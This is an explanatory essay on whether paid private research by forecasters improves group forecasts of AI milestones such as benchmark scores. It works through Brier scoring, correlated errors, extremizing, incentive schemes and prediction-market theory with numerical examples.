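# Whether Paid Private Forecasting Research Improves Aggregate Accuracy on AI Milestones

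## What is being asked and how accuracy is scored

Governments, companies and researchers who plan around progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often rely on group forecasts from expert panels, forecasting websites and prediction markets. Some forecasters do research before they give a forecast, and some of them are paid for it or spend their own money on it. This research may make the group's forecast more accurate, or it may do little more than improve the forecasters' own rankings.

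A typical question is *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), which the public forecasting website Good Judgment Open posted in February 2026. It concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, publishes AI models' scores on the test, and the answer will be taken from its figures on 18 December. At the start of February, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 38.3%. Forecasters divide 100% probability among seven score ranges, and an early crowd forecast gave a 66% chance that the top score would be 55% or more.

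Suppose a client pays one forecaster to study this question for a week. She plots earlier scores, reads what the developers have announced and runs sample problems on current models. Her estimate of the chance that the top score will be at least 55% rises from 60% to 80%. She enters the new estimate on the site, where it is one of many forecasts.

### Individual, aggregate and net gain

The week of research has produced an individual gain if the forecaster's own forecast has become more accurate, and an aggregate gain if the aggregate forecast (the single prediction drawn from many people) has. It has produced a net gain only if the improvement is worth more than the research cost.

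A forecaster can improve her own accuracy without doing much for the group's. In a plain average of a hundred people, her revision of twenty points moves the result by a fifth of a point. If she spent the week learning what most of the others already knew, she adds little to the group's knowledge. A forecaster with a mediocre record may contribute more if she knows a fact that nobody else does. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, studied the geopolitical forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They caution that a forecaster's rank is not the same as her contribution to overall accuracy.

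Whether the research produces a net gain depends on how people use the forecast. Suppose a company can spend $70,000 now to avoid a loss of $100,000 if models reach the score. On average, the precaution pays when the probability is above 70%. A week of research that moves the aggregate from 66% to 66.2% would not change the company's decision, so it would be worth nothing to the company. A move from 66% to 72% would change the decision, but the expected saving would be only $2,000, which may not cover a week of skilled work. A trader's profit from research is also largely another trader's loss, so it does not measure what a better price is worth to the people who read it.

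Private research is information gathering that takes money or time and whose findings the forecaster has no obligation to share. The forecaster's week counts as private research, though she may still post a comment explaining her forecast.

A pooled forecast, one of the two main ways groups turn many views into one prediction, is a mean, median or weighted average of separately stated predictions. For example, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) concerned a set of very hard mathematics problems. When 15 people had answered, their pooled forecast had a median of 65.7% and quartiles of 52% and 78.5%.

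In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at $0.30, one can read the price as a probability of about 30%. One determined trader can move the price substantially. Atanasov and colleagues describe a play-money market with an automated market maker and prices from $0 to $100, where buying 100 shares on a new question raised the price from $50.00 to $59.87. When the probability forecasts of a hundred people are averaged instead, one person can shift the average by at most one percentage point.

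### The Brier score

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. If the top score does reach 55%, the forecaster's old answer of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and her new answer of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If it falls short, the same answers score 0.36 and 0.64, so her research has made her score worse. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. Atanasov and colleagues use a version that adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score on yes-or-no questions and gives a range of 0 to 2.

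The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and states r, she expects a score of p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The second term is zero only when she states what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

The remaining term, p(1 − p), is her uncertainty about the event, the part that research can reduce. Suppose she is at 60% and expects a week of research to move her to 80% with probability two-thirds and to 20% with probability one-third. Her expected score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 without the research and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 with it, whichever way she moves. The research therefore improves her score by 0.08 on average, although it may worsen her score on any single question.

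A better forecaster scores better only on average, and it can take many questions for the difference to show. If every event has a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who always says 70% will beat one who always says 60% by an average of 0.01 per question, but the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes about 340 independent questions for the expected lead to reach twice its standard error. Even the IARPA tournaments, which were large, produced only 85 to 147 resolved questions a season.

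AI forecasting offers far fewer independent trials. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey of 421 people. It covers five benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), but scores on them tend to rise together, so they amount to fewer than five independent trials. With so few trials, an ordinary gain in aggregate accuracy from private research could easily go undetected.

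Timing also affects the score. In the IARPA tournaments, a forecaster's score on a question was the average of her daily scores while the question was open, and the median question stayed open for 82 days. Research that gave her the right answer early therefore improved her score more than the same research in the final week.

### How money reaches forecasters

The simplest arrangement is a fee for time or participation. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey (LEAP) of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are forecasters with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments. For each survey of five or six questions, experts receive $166.67, superforecasters $83.33 and members of the public $8. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. The groups differ in much besides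 pay, so these figures do not prove that fees have no effect, but superforecasters spent twice as long as experts for half the money, so a higher fee does not necessarily mean more effort. The survey clock also paused whenever a respondent left the page, even to look something up, so the recorded times omit much of any private research.

A prize for accuracy pays for results. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* announced a $10,000 prize pool, to be awarded based on forecasts as they stood on 17 January. Research after that date could improve a forecaster's position on the website's leaderboards but could not win any of the money. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a contest in which makers of forecasting bots competed for $50,000. Many sponsors pay forecasters a fee as well as prizes. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* page offers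 $200 per six months for completing at least 80% of the surveys, with a $300 bonus for the most accurate tier after the second six months. LEAP supplements its fee with prizes for accuracy and for the best written rationales.

Money can also buy data, through a subscription to a market-research service or computing time to run a benchmark before anyone has published the result. The seller controls how private purchased data is, because it can sell the same file to other customers.

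Traders pay for research out of their trading profits. A trader who concludes that a 30-cent contract is worth 50 cents expects to make 20 cents on each one she buys at 30 cents. She profits from the gap between her estimate and the market price, so she has reason to keep her estimate private until she has bought.

A grant for published research works the other way, since the funder pays once and every forecaster can read the findings. The findings become shared information, and averaging the forecasts does not remove errors in them. This can happen even without a grant, as it did in the survey in Epoch AI's analysis. Its organisers gave respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion for the combined yearly revenue of three AI companies, but the figure for one of them, OpenAI, was already months old. Everyone who multiplied that baseline by a growth rate started from the same outdated figure.

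### Why a fee may buy nothing new

A client who hires a forecaster usually cannot observe how much work she does. *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* (2014) treats this as moral hazard, the economist's term for a buyer's inability to ensure effort after the deal is made. The client cannot tell from the outcome either. If she gave an event an 80% chance and it did not happen, she may have researched well and been unlucky, or she may have guessed.

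*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes the problem as a sequence of steps. The sponsor first announces how payment will depend on the forecaster's report and the outcome. The forecaster, who alone knows what the research would cost her, then decides whether to do it and submits her report. Once the outcome is known, she receives the payment, and her net gain is that payment minus any research cost.

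Under a flat fee, the forecaster keeps more money if she skips the research, though professional pride or the hope of another contract may still lead her to do it. If the sponsor instead pays her $1,000 multiplied by one minus her Brier score, the week of research in the earlier example improves her expected score by 0.08 and raises her expected pay by $80. The research is then financially worthwhile only if it costs her less than $80. If it costs her $2,000, the multiplier has to be $25,000 for her to break even. Most forecasting contests spread their accuracy prizes over many people and many questions, so the reward for improving any one forecast is far smaller than that.

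*Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) points out that some scoring rules give forecasters no reason to gather costly information, even when honest reporting is in their interest. Its mathematical results favour the quadratic rule (the family that includes the Brier score) and the logarithmic rule, each under different conditions.

Even a well-designed prize can reward real research that adds no new information to the aggregate. It pays a forecaster for becoming more accurate than she was, and she can do that by reading what everyone else has already read.

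### What counts as an AI milestone

An AI milestone is a dated, checkable event or value in AI progress. Types of milestones differ mainly in how long forecasters wait for an answer. The table draws on the questions described earlier and on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a LEAP survey from April and May 2026.

| Kind of milestone | Example | When the answer arrives | Source |
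|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Top score on Humanity's Last Exam | 18 December 2026, ten months after the question opened | Good Judgment Open |
| Release date or other company event | Whether OpenAI files for a stock-market listing before 15 March 2026 | By the deadline at the latest | *FutureEval Spring Results* |
| Task length | Longest software task, in hours of human expert work, that a model completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | About eight months after the survey | Forecasting Research Institute |
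| Revenue | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | About a year, once figures are public | Epoch AI |
| "General AI" date | Year in which most LEAP panelists agree that artificial general intelligence exists | Median expert forecast: 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |

Two questions about the same measure can take very different amounts of time to resolve. LEAP respondents forecast the task length that models would reach by the end of 2026, and also the year in which a model would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert's answer to the second question was 2030.

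Some forecasts cannot be scored even when the question's resolution date is near. The survey that Epoch AI analysed asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk. OpenAI removed that category from its risk framework in April 2025, so the forecasts could not be scored, however much work went into them. LEAP's organisers dropped a question about AI in school lessons from their analysis because respondents had misread it. Scenarios, in which forecasters judge several outcomes together, carry a similar risk. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* compares LEAP's "slow progress" scenario, in which household robots can already make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, with a Metaculus forecast that put a reliable household robot in mid-2032. A respondent who expects slow progress in software but no such robots has no clear answer to give.

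The "general AI" question raises the hardest problem. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves on whether more than half of the panelists agree that such a system exists, so a forecaster could do well by studying the panelists instead of the machines. She would also wait a long time for the result, since the experts' median forecast gives only a 25% probability to a date of 2039 or earlier, even assuming the panel reaches agreement before 2100.

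A Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so it can't be calculated until the outcome is known. Organisers can split a distant date into nearer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the event happens by 2030, but forecasters' scores barely differ while the probabilities are small. If one forecaster gives 2%, another gives 5%, and the event doesn't happen, they score 0.0004 and 0.0025.

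*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* proposes another way to handle long-dated questions, which is to ask them alongside short-dated ones, find out who is accurate on the short-dated ones, and look at what those people believe about the rest. No one yet knows whether people who accurately predict next year's benchmark scores will also be accurate about the date of general AI, and the panel's organisers plan to study how the two kinds of accuracy relate. Until long-dated questions resolve, any measured benefit of private research in AI forecasting will come from milestones a few months or a year away.

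## When one person's research improves an average

Suppose twenty people each give a single number for the top score on Humanity's Last Exam on 18 December, and a website publishes their average. One of them spends a week on research. How much this improves the average depends mostly on which of her errors she corrects. Some are hers alone, and others she shares with the rest of the group because they all read the same leaderboard or started from the same outdated figure.

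### Shared and individual error

We can write each forecaster's error as c + u, where c is the same for everyone and u differs from person to person. Both average zero over many questions. The shared part c has variance C, and the individual part u has variance U. The individual parts are independent of c and of one another. One forecaster's mean squared error, the average squared gap between her forecast and the outcome, is then C + U.

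The error of the average of n forecasts is c + (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n. Averaging does not reduce the shared part, c, because every forecast contains it. The individual parts partly cancel. Their sum has variance nU, and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves U/n. The mean squared error of the average is therefore C + U/n. Adding people shrinks U/n towards zero but does not change C.

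Let C = 4 and U = 16, so the typical shared error is 2 percentage points and the typical individual error is 4. One forecaster has a mean squared error of 20, and the average of twenty forecasters has a mean squared error of 4 + 16/20 = 4.80.

If the researcher removes only her individual error, for instance by finding a mistake in her own spreadsheet, the other nineteen individual errors remain and the average's error is 4 + (19 × 16)/400 = 4.76. If she removes her whole error, her own error falls from 20 to 0, but the average still contains nineteen-twentieths of c, and its error is (19/20)² × 4 + 0.76 = 4.37. If she also publishes what she learned about c, and everyone corrects for it before forecasting, only the nineteen individual errors remain and the average's error is 0.76. The same week of work therefore reduces the average's error more than nine times as much when she publishes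 as when she keeps her findings private.

Perfect research sets an upper limit on the improvement. Part of c usually comes from events that nobody could have foreseen, such as a surprise model release. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) calls this irreducible uncertainty. If such events account for 3 of the 4 units of C, publication lowers the average's error only to 3.76. Publication can also do harm, because a mistaken finding that everyone adopts becomes a new shared error.

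Many surveys, including LEAP, report a median instead of a mean, so her forecast affects the result only through its rank among the answers. Suppose the other nineteen answers run from 48% to 56%, with 52% in the middle, and her research raises her estimate from 55% to 70%. The median does not move, because she was already in the upper half. If she had started in the lower half, the median would have risen only slightly, however high her new estimate was. A median limits the effect of a single extreme answer, whether that answer is careless or correct.

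*Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) compares the median and the mean in experiments where people estimated a biased coin's chance of heads after seeing a shared set of flips. When everyone also saw some private flips, the median's typical error was 7.8 points, against 7.5 for the mean. When only some people saw private flips, the gap widened, with errors of 14.5 points for the median and 12.8 for the mean. However, the median beat the mean on the easiest of five sets of trivia questions in the same comparison.

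### How many independent experts a crowd is worth

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that sources with correlated errors are worth a smaller number of independent ones. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu) gives a formula for this number. If ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, n forecasters are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters of the same individual accuracy.

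In the example, the shared fraction of one person's error variance is ρ = C/(C + U) = 0.2. The average of twenty forecasters is as accurate as the average of 20/4.8, or about 4.2, independent ones. For a hundred forecasters, the equivalent number is about 4.8, and it stays below 1/ρ = 5 however many people join. Doubling the group from twenty to forty lowers the average's error from 4.80 to 4.40, a slightly smaller improvement than if one of the twenty removed her whole error.

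Real correlations can be much higher. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) estimates ρ at 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, using the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023. At 0.80, averaging any number of forecasters reduces error no more than averaging 1.25 independent ones would. Compared with a single forecaster, averaging five people lowered the mean squared error of next-quarter growth forecasts by 16%, and averaging fifteen lowered it by 18%. For inflation, the reductions were 34% and 39%.

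Diebold and colleagues also prove that the formula holds on average for groups drawn at random from a panel, even if its members differ in accuracy, as long as ρ comes from the panel's average variance and covariance. The formula therefore describes how much one more ordinary forecaster improves the average. A forecaster who knows something the others do not can improve it far more. The estimates for growth and inflation do not carry over to AI milestones, and AI surveys have too few resolved questions to yield a reliable ρ.

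Broomell and Budescu attribute the correlation between experts to common data and similar training. In their model, two people's judgments become more alike when they weight the evidence the same way and make fewer random errors. Research that makes everyone more careful therefore raises ρ. If all twenty forecasters in the example removed their individual errors, each would improve from 20 to 4, but the average would improve only from 4.80 to 4, a small gain for twenty weeks of work.

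If all twenty buy the same report, the average can get worse even as each forecaster improves. Suppose a research firm sells an estimate with a mean squared error of 20, the same as each forecaster's, and its error is uncorrelated with theirs. To minimise her own expected error, each buyer gives the report and her earlier estimate equal weight, which cuts her error from 20 to 10. The average is then half the report and half the old average, so its error rises from 4.80 to 20/4 + 4.80/4 = 6.20. The correlation between the forecasters' errors rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so their average is now only as accurate as that of 1.6 independent forecasters with the same individual error.

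The problem is that the same evidence enters the average twenty times. If the organiser had entered the report once, as a twenty-first forecast, the error would have fallen to 4.40. A twenty-first forecaster who was as accurate as the report but had the usual shared error would have lowered it only to 4.76. Broomell and Budescu cite a 1978 analysis by Hogarth for the general point that new experts are more valuable if they lower the group's average correlation than if they are simply the most accurate individuals available.

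A more accurate report does improve the average. If the report's error is 4, each buyer gives it five-sixths of the weight and reduces her own error to 3.33, while the average's error falls to 2.91. The average of all twenty forecasts is then only a little more accurate than any one buyer's forecast. In this example, the average improves only if the report's error is below about 9.2, although each buyer's own forecast improves whatever the report's error.

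### Weights and corrections for shared information

An organiser who cannot make forecasters publish can still try to combine their answers better. The oldest method is to give more weight to accurate forecasters. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) says that most forecasters trace the field to work by Reid and by Bates and Granger in the late 1960s. The Bates–Granger formula uses the variances and correlations of forecasters' errors to find the weights that minimise the error of the combined forecast.

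Suppose the researcher lowers her individual variance from 16 to 4 but still has the shared error. The best weights count her forecast four times as heavily as anyone else's, which lowers the average's error from 4.77 under equal weights to 4.70. The gain is small because the weights add up to one, so an error that everyone has in full stays in the average under any weights. Weighting helps much more if she doesn't have the shared error. If her forecast is perfect and receives half the total weight, the average's error falls to 1.21.

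To do this, the organiser has to know whom to trust. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* explains that estimating skill and correlations from a short record introduces errors that can make the result worse than a simple average. Atanasov and colleagues report that weighting by past accuracy consistently beat equal weights in geopolitical forecasting, where tournaments ran to hundreds of questions over several years. AI forecasters have much shorter records. Even a long record would show only who is usually accurate, and the organiser also needs to know who has recently studied the question.

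Another approach corrects the average for the excess weight it gives to shared information. Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, prove that stock analysts' average forecast of company earnings has this flaw. An analyst with noisy private evidence sensibly moves only part of the way from the common view towards what that evidence suggests. Averaging many analysts' forecasts cancels the noise, but the average still moves only part of the way. Kim and colleagues recommend adding a positive multiple of the average's latest change to its current value. If new private evidence caused the change, the average has moved in the right direction but not far enough.

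Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, instead ask each person for her own estimate and her prediction of the others' average estimate. Suppose public evidence points to a top score of 50%, the true answer is 60%, and each member of a large group has a private clue that deserves as much weight as the public evidence. Their average estimate is 55%. Each person expects the others' clues to resemble hers only in part, so the average prediction of the others' estimates is 52.5%. The 2.5-point gap shows that the group's private evidence points upwards. The simplest version of the method, the minimal pivot, adds the gap to the average estimate once and gives 57.5%.

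Rilling proposes adding the gap twice, which gives 60% here. This is exactly right only because the private clues should get half the weight in this example. In a large group that fits the model, twice the gap is the largest correction of this kind that never does worse than the simple average in expectation. This correction beat the simple average in all twelve datasets that Rilling tested. The typical error fell by about 9% for estimates of calories in pictured food, but by less than 1% for first-round games in a college basketball tournament. In the coin experiments, Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped most when the coin's true chance of heads was near 50% and less near 0 or 100%.

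These corrections do little when only one person has done research. Suppose nineteen people answer 50%, one researcher correctly answers 60%, and all twenty expect the others to average 50%. The average estimate is 50.5%, the average guess about the others is 50%, and Rilling's version gives 51.5%. The method works well when many people each have different private evidence. If only one person has any, she has to share it or her estimate has to get much more weight for the average to reflect it well.

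### Pushing the average towards 0 or 1

An average of probability forecasts can be too cautious even if every forecaster has used her own evidence correctly. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip that lands heads. Each correctly says there is a two-thirds chance that the coin is two-headed. If they saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is also two-thirds. If they saw different flips, it is four-fifths, because each head doubles the odds and two heads make them 4 to 1. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so the organiser cannot tell from them which answer is right.

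Extremizing means moving an average probability closer to 0 or 1 to allow for such differences in evidence. Baron and colleagues turn an average p into pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), which raises the odds to the power a. With a = 2.5, an average of 60% becomes 73%. In the coin example, the right value of a is 2 if the forecasters saw different flips and 1 (no adjustment) if they saw the same one.

Baron and colleagues give two reasons why averages tend to need this adjustment. First, if someone's forecast should be 95%, it can be at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. A median largely avoids this problem. Second, each forecaster knows that others may have evidence she lacks, so she keeps her forecast closer to 50%, which affects medians as well as means. When people with different evidence all say 60%, someone who had seen all of it would have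 reason to be more confident.

If twenty forecasters all give a probability of two-thirds because they bought the same report, extremizing makes their average worse. With a = 2.5, the average becomes 85%. If two-thirds was the right probability, the expected Brier score rises from 0.222 to 0.256, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. An organiser who plans to extremize therefore needs to know whether the forecasters' research drew on different evidence.

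According to *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, the adjustment should move the forecast away from the prior probability, meaning the probability before forecasters saw their evidence, which is not always towards the nearer end of the scale. If similar events happen 5% of the time and the evidence has brought forecasters up to 30%, the adjustment should raise the 30% rather than lower it towards 0%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that weighted averages of quantities, such as benchmark scores, need a similar correction.

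Analysts can abuse their freedom to choose a, which *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, gives as a reason for scepticism. Satopää and colleagues warn that analysts who choose a by testing values on past questions may fit it to chance patterns. Baron and colleagues found cases in which the best a was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

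### Paying for accuracy, effort or contribution

In the example with C = 4 and U = 16, suppose a sponsor pays the researcher $100 for each unit by which she lowers her own expected squared error. Perfect research earns her an extra $2,000 whether she keeps her findings private, which improves the average by 0.43, or publishes them, which improves it by 4.04. If the sponsor instead offers a fixed prize to the most accurate forecaster, publishing reduces her chance of winning, because it lowers each rival's error from 20 to 16.

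A score for individual accuracy also rewards copying. If the site displays the average of the other nineteen forecasts, she can enter that number and cut her own expected error from 20 to 4.84 without doing any research.

A sponsor could instead pay her for her marginal contribution, which is the average's error without her forecast minus its error with it. The table applies this rule to the example.

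| What she does | Her own error | Error of the average | Her marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 20 | 4.80 | 0.04 |
| Copies the average of the other nineteen | 4.84 | 4.84 | 0 |
| Removes her whole error and tells nobody | 0 | 4.37 | 0.47 |
| Removes her whole error and publishes what she learned about c | 0 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

This rule pays nothing for copying, but it discourages publication even more than a score for individual accuracy does. Once the other nineteen have used her findings, their average is already good without her, and her measured contribution drops from 0.47 to 0.08. The sponsor can avoid this by comparing the final average with the average before she published, which would credit her with about 4.1. The sponsor then has to separate the effect of her findings from the effect of any other news that arrived in the meantime. Market scoring rules make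 a similar comparison, paying each trader for improving on the previous price.

Paying for contribution also requires a much higher rate. If the research costs her $2,000 and she keeps the results private, she breaks even only if the sponsor pays about $4,650 per unit of contribution, compared with $100 per unit of individual accuracy. The improvement in the average is also small compared with the luck in any single outcome, so her actual payment would vary widely.

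Team scores give forecasters a more direct reason to share. Atanasov and colleagues describe teams of top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, which competed in the IARPA tournaments. Team members could exchange information, and they received a team accuracy score as well as their own. A forecaster who shares her findings raises the team's score, but a teammate who does no work benefits too, which weakens the reason to do demanding research.

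Scoring rules designed to induce research raise the reward for accuracy until it covers the cost of the work. Here, the $100 rate is just enough if the research costs $2,000. This gives one forecaster enough reason to do the research, but a sponsor who offers the same rate to all twenty may pay $40,000 for them all to make the same discovery. If the first person to make it publishes it, the average's error falls to 0.76, so the other nineteen weeks of research could reduce the error by at most 0.76.

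One week of private research at $2,000 is worth buying only if the sponsor values each unit of improvement in the average at more than about $4,650. If the contract requires publication, the threshold falls to about $495.

Publishing the findings can be essential when people know different parts of an answer. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, describe a case with three equally likely possibilities. One expert has ruled out the first, and another has ruled out the second. Each gives the third a probability of 50%, so their average is also 50%, even though their combined knowledge is enough to establish that the third is true.

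Their proposed remedy is a play-money prediction market with a chat. When trading ends, a random draw decides whether each contract pays out, with a probability equal to its final price. A trader with good evidence can therefore gain by buying contracts and then posting the evidence, if it convinces the others and raises the price. Sponsors would give participants real assets in proportion to their final play-money balances. Because the payout does not depend on the true answer, such a market could cover questions that will not resolve for decades. Osipov and Osipov show in a theoretical model that participants can reach an equilibrium in which they share what they know. In practice, the same payout would also reward a trader who persuaded the others with bad evidence.

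## When traders' research improves a market price

A forecaster who keeps her findings to herself barely moves an average, because her forecast is one of many, but a trader can move a market price much further. If the trader trusts her findings and has enough money, she can keep buying until the price reaches her own estimate, even if nobody else changes their mind. But other traders can learn from the new price, which reduces what they would gain from doing their own research.

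### Why a price cannot reflect all research

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) concluded in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that a market with costly research cannot settle at a price that reflects all of it. If the price did, traders who skipped the research could learn the findings from the price and trade on the same terms as those who had paid for it, so every researcher would be better off not paying. But if they all stopped, the price would reflect no research, and the first trader to resume it could make a profit.

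"On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets" (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) shows how a market can settle at a price that reflects some of its traders' research. In the paper's model, an asset's return has two parts: one that traders can learn in advance by paying a fixed cost, and one that nobody can learn. Traders who do not pay see only the price. Because the supply of the asset also varies at random, they cannot tell whether a high price means that the researchers have found good news or that the asset is scarce. As more traders pay, their orders cause more of the price movement, so those who do not pay learn more from it for free, and the advantage of paying shrinks. The number of researchers stops growing when that advantage only just covers the cost.

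Grossman and Stiglitz work out how informative the price is at that point. Let c be the cost of research, a the traders' aversion to risk, and n the variance of the learnable part of the return divided by the variance of the unlearnable part. The price fails to reflect a fraction (e²ᵃᶜ − 1)/n of the variation in the learnable part. Suppose the two parts vary equally (n = 1). The price then reflects 51% of that variation when ac is 0.2, and 89% when research costs a quarter as much (ac = 0.05). When ac is above about 0.35, no trader pays for research.

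This formula does not include the amount of random variation, or noise, in supply. More noise hides the findings better, but that makes research more profitable, so more traders do it, and in this model the two effects exactly cancel. The exact cancellation depends on the model's assumptions about risk and normally distributed returns. If there is no noise and research is cheap enough for one trader to profit from it, the market has no equilibrium.

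In later models, the noise comes from noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to evidence about the outcome. On an AI contract, they might be fans of one developer or a company insuring itself against rapid progress. Their losses pay for the research. A researcher can win little in a market that attracts only careful, well-informed people, and Grossman and Stiglitz predict little trading where prices already reveal a great deal. They also argue that an extra contract on the same asset can remove the noise, because traders can compare the two prices and infer what the researchers found. Related contracts on one AI milestone, such as several score thresholds, could weaken the reward for research in the same way.

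### A market that pays for research

A sponsor can fund research without relying on noise traders. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a market scoring rule, an automated market that pays traders for improving the price. Any trader can replace the current probability with her own. Once the outcome is known, she receives the score of her probability minus the score of the one she replaced.

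In the logarithmic version, a forecast that gave probability p to the actual outcome scores b × ln p. The sponsor chooses b, the liquidity parameter, which sets how much money an improvement earns. A trader who moves the price from p₀ to p receives b × ln(p/p₀) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it does not, where a negative amount is a loss.

Suppose b is $1,000 and the price is 40%. A trader expects her research to raise her belief to 70% with probability 0.4 and lower it to 20% with probability 0.6. In either case she moves the price to her new belief.

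| Her belief after the research | Chance of this result | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it does not | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | $560 | −$693 | $184 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −$693 | $288 | $92 |

In the first row, she pays $693 for 1,253 contracts that pay $1 each, an average of 55 cents per contract. Her expected profit over both rows, before she pays for the research, is 0.4 × $184 + 0.6 × $92, or about $128, so the research is worth doing if it costs her less than that. For other values of b, her expected profit is about 0.128b.

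Because the price now equals the trader's forecast, the aggregate gains as much accuracy as she does. The price's expected Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.18.

A second trader who buys the same finding earns nothing, because the first trader has already moved the price to 70% or 20%. Anyone who trusts the first trader can learn her conclusion from the price without paying. But they do not learn her reasons, so they cannot check her work or apply it to another question.

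The sponsor's cost depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade in between, because each trader in effect pays off the one before. From an opening price of 40%, the sponsor's worst loss is b × ln(1/0.4), or about $916, if traders push the price to 100% and the event happens. If the event does not happen, the sponsor loses at most $511. The expected cost of this one trader's research is $128, the same as her expected profit. Hanson notes that sponsors minimise their expected payments by opening the market at their own honest estimate, because they then avoid paying traders for information they already have.

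### Markets with little funding

Many questions about AI milestones take more than $128 worth of work to research. If a week of research costs $2,000 and has the same effect on the trader's beliefs, she breaks even only if b is about $15,600, which exposes the sponsor to a loss of up to $14,300. If b is $50, the sponsor can lose no more than $46, but the trader can expect to make only $6.42 by trading on the week's research, before subtracting its cost.

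A thinly funded AI market can still collect what people already know, but it is worse at producing new findings. If someone with a hunch pushes the price from 40% to 70%, she can lose at most $35. Another trader who is confident that 40% was right expects to earn $9.60 by moving it back. That may be enough for a minute's work, but it will not pay anyone to run a benchmark or study a developer's plans.

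More funding helps only if traders have enough money to move the price. *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (2023) describes a trade-off in which small trades make prices unstable when liquidity is low, but prices can converge slowly when it is high. With the liquidity parameter b at $15,600, moving the price from 40% to 70% takes about $10,800. A skilled forecaster with $500 to spend would move it from 40% by less than two percentage points.

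Traders' wealth is central to Siemroth's (2014) model in *Why prediction markets work*. Traders start with different opinions and amounts of money, and decide how much effort to put into research. Wealthier traders research more because they have more to lose from a bad bet, and their larger trades also affect the price more. People with extreme opinions do little research because they do not expect it to change their minds. In one numerical example, the market's average error is 10 percentage points smaller than in a model without research. The benefit can disappear if wealthier traders start out with worse opinions, which is possible on AI questions if people have grown rich by betting on rapid progress.

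The trader's reward also does not depend on how much others benefit from the price. If a company can spend $50,000 to avoid a $100,000 loss, a rise in the price from 40% to 70% saves it $20,000 on average. The research is therefore worth $8,000 to the company before its result is known, but the trader still expects only $128. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a forum post, argues that b should therefore reflect how important a question is. It adds that the sponsor pays for information that becomes public, so each company that would benefit has a reason to let another pay.

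### Traders who agree on a wrong price

A market may fail to combine its traders' information even when together they have all they need. Suppose a contract pays $1 if exactly one of two AI developers releases a new model by the end of the year. One trader knows what the first developer will do, and another knows what the second will do. The two releases are independent, and each has a 50% chance.

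If the first trader knows that her developer will release a model, the contract pays only if the other developer does not, and if she knows that hers will not, it pays only if the other does. She sees a 50% chance of payment in both cases, and the second trader reasons in the same way. Both value the contract at 50 cents whatever they know, so neither has a reason to trade and neither learns anything from the price. If they shared their information, they would know whether the contract is worth $0 or $1.

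*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) identifies the contracts that can get stuck in this way. A security (a tradable contract) is non-separable if some shared starting belief leaves its value uncertain while every trader's private information leads to the same estimate. Otherwise, it is separable. A contract that pays only if both developers release a model is separable. A trader who knows that her developer will not release one knows the contract is worthless and profits by selling until the price reaches zero.

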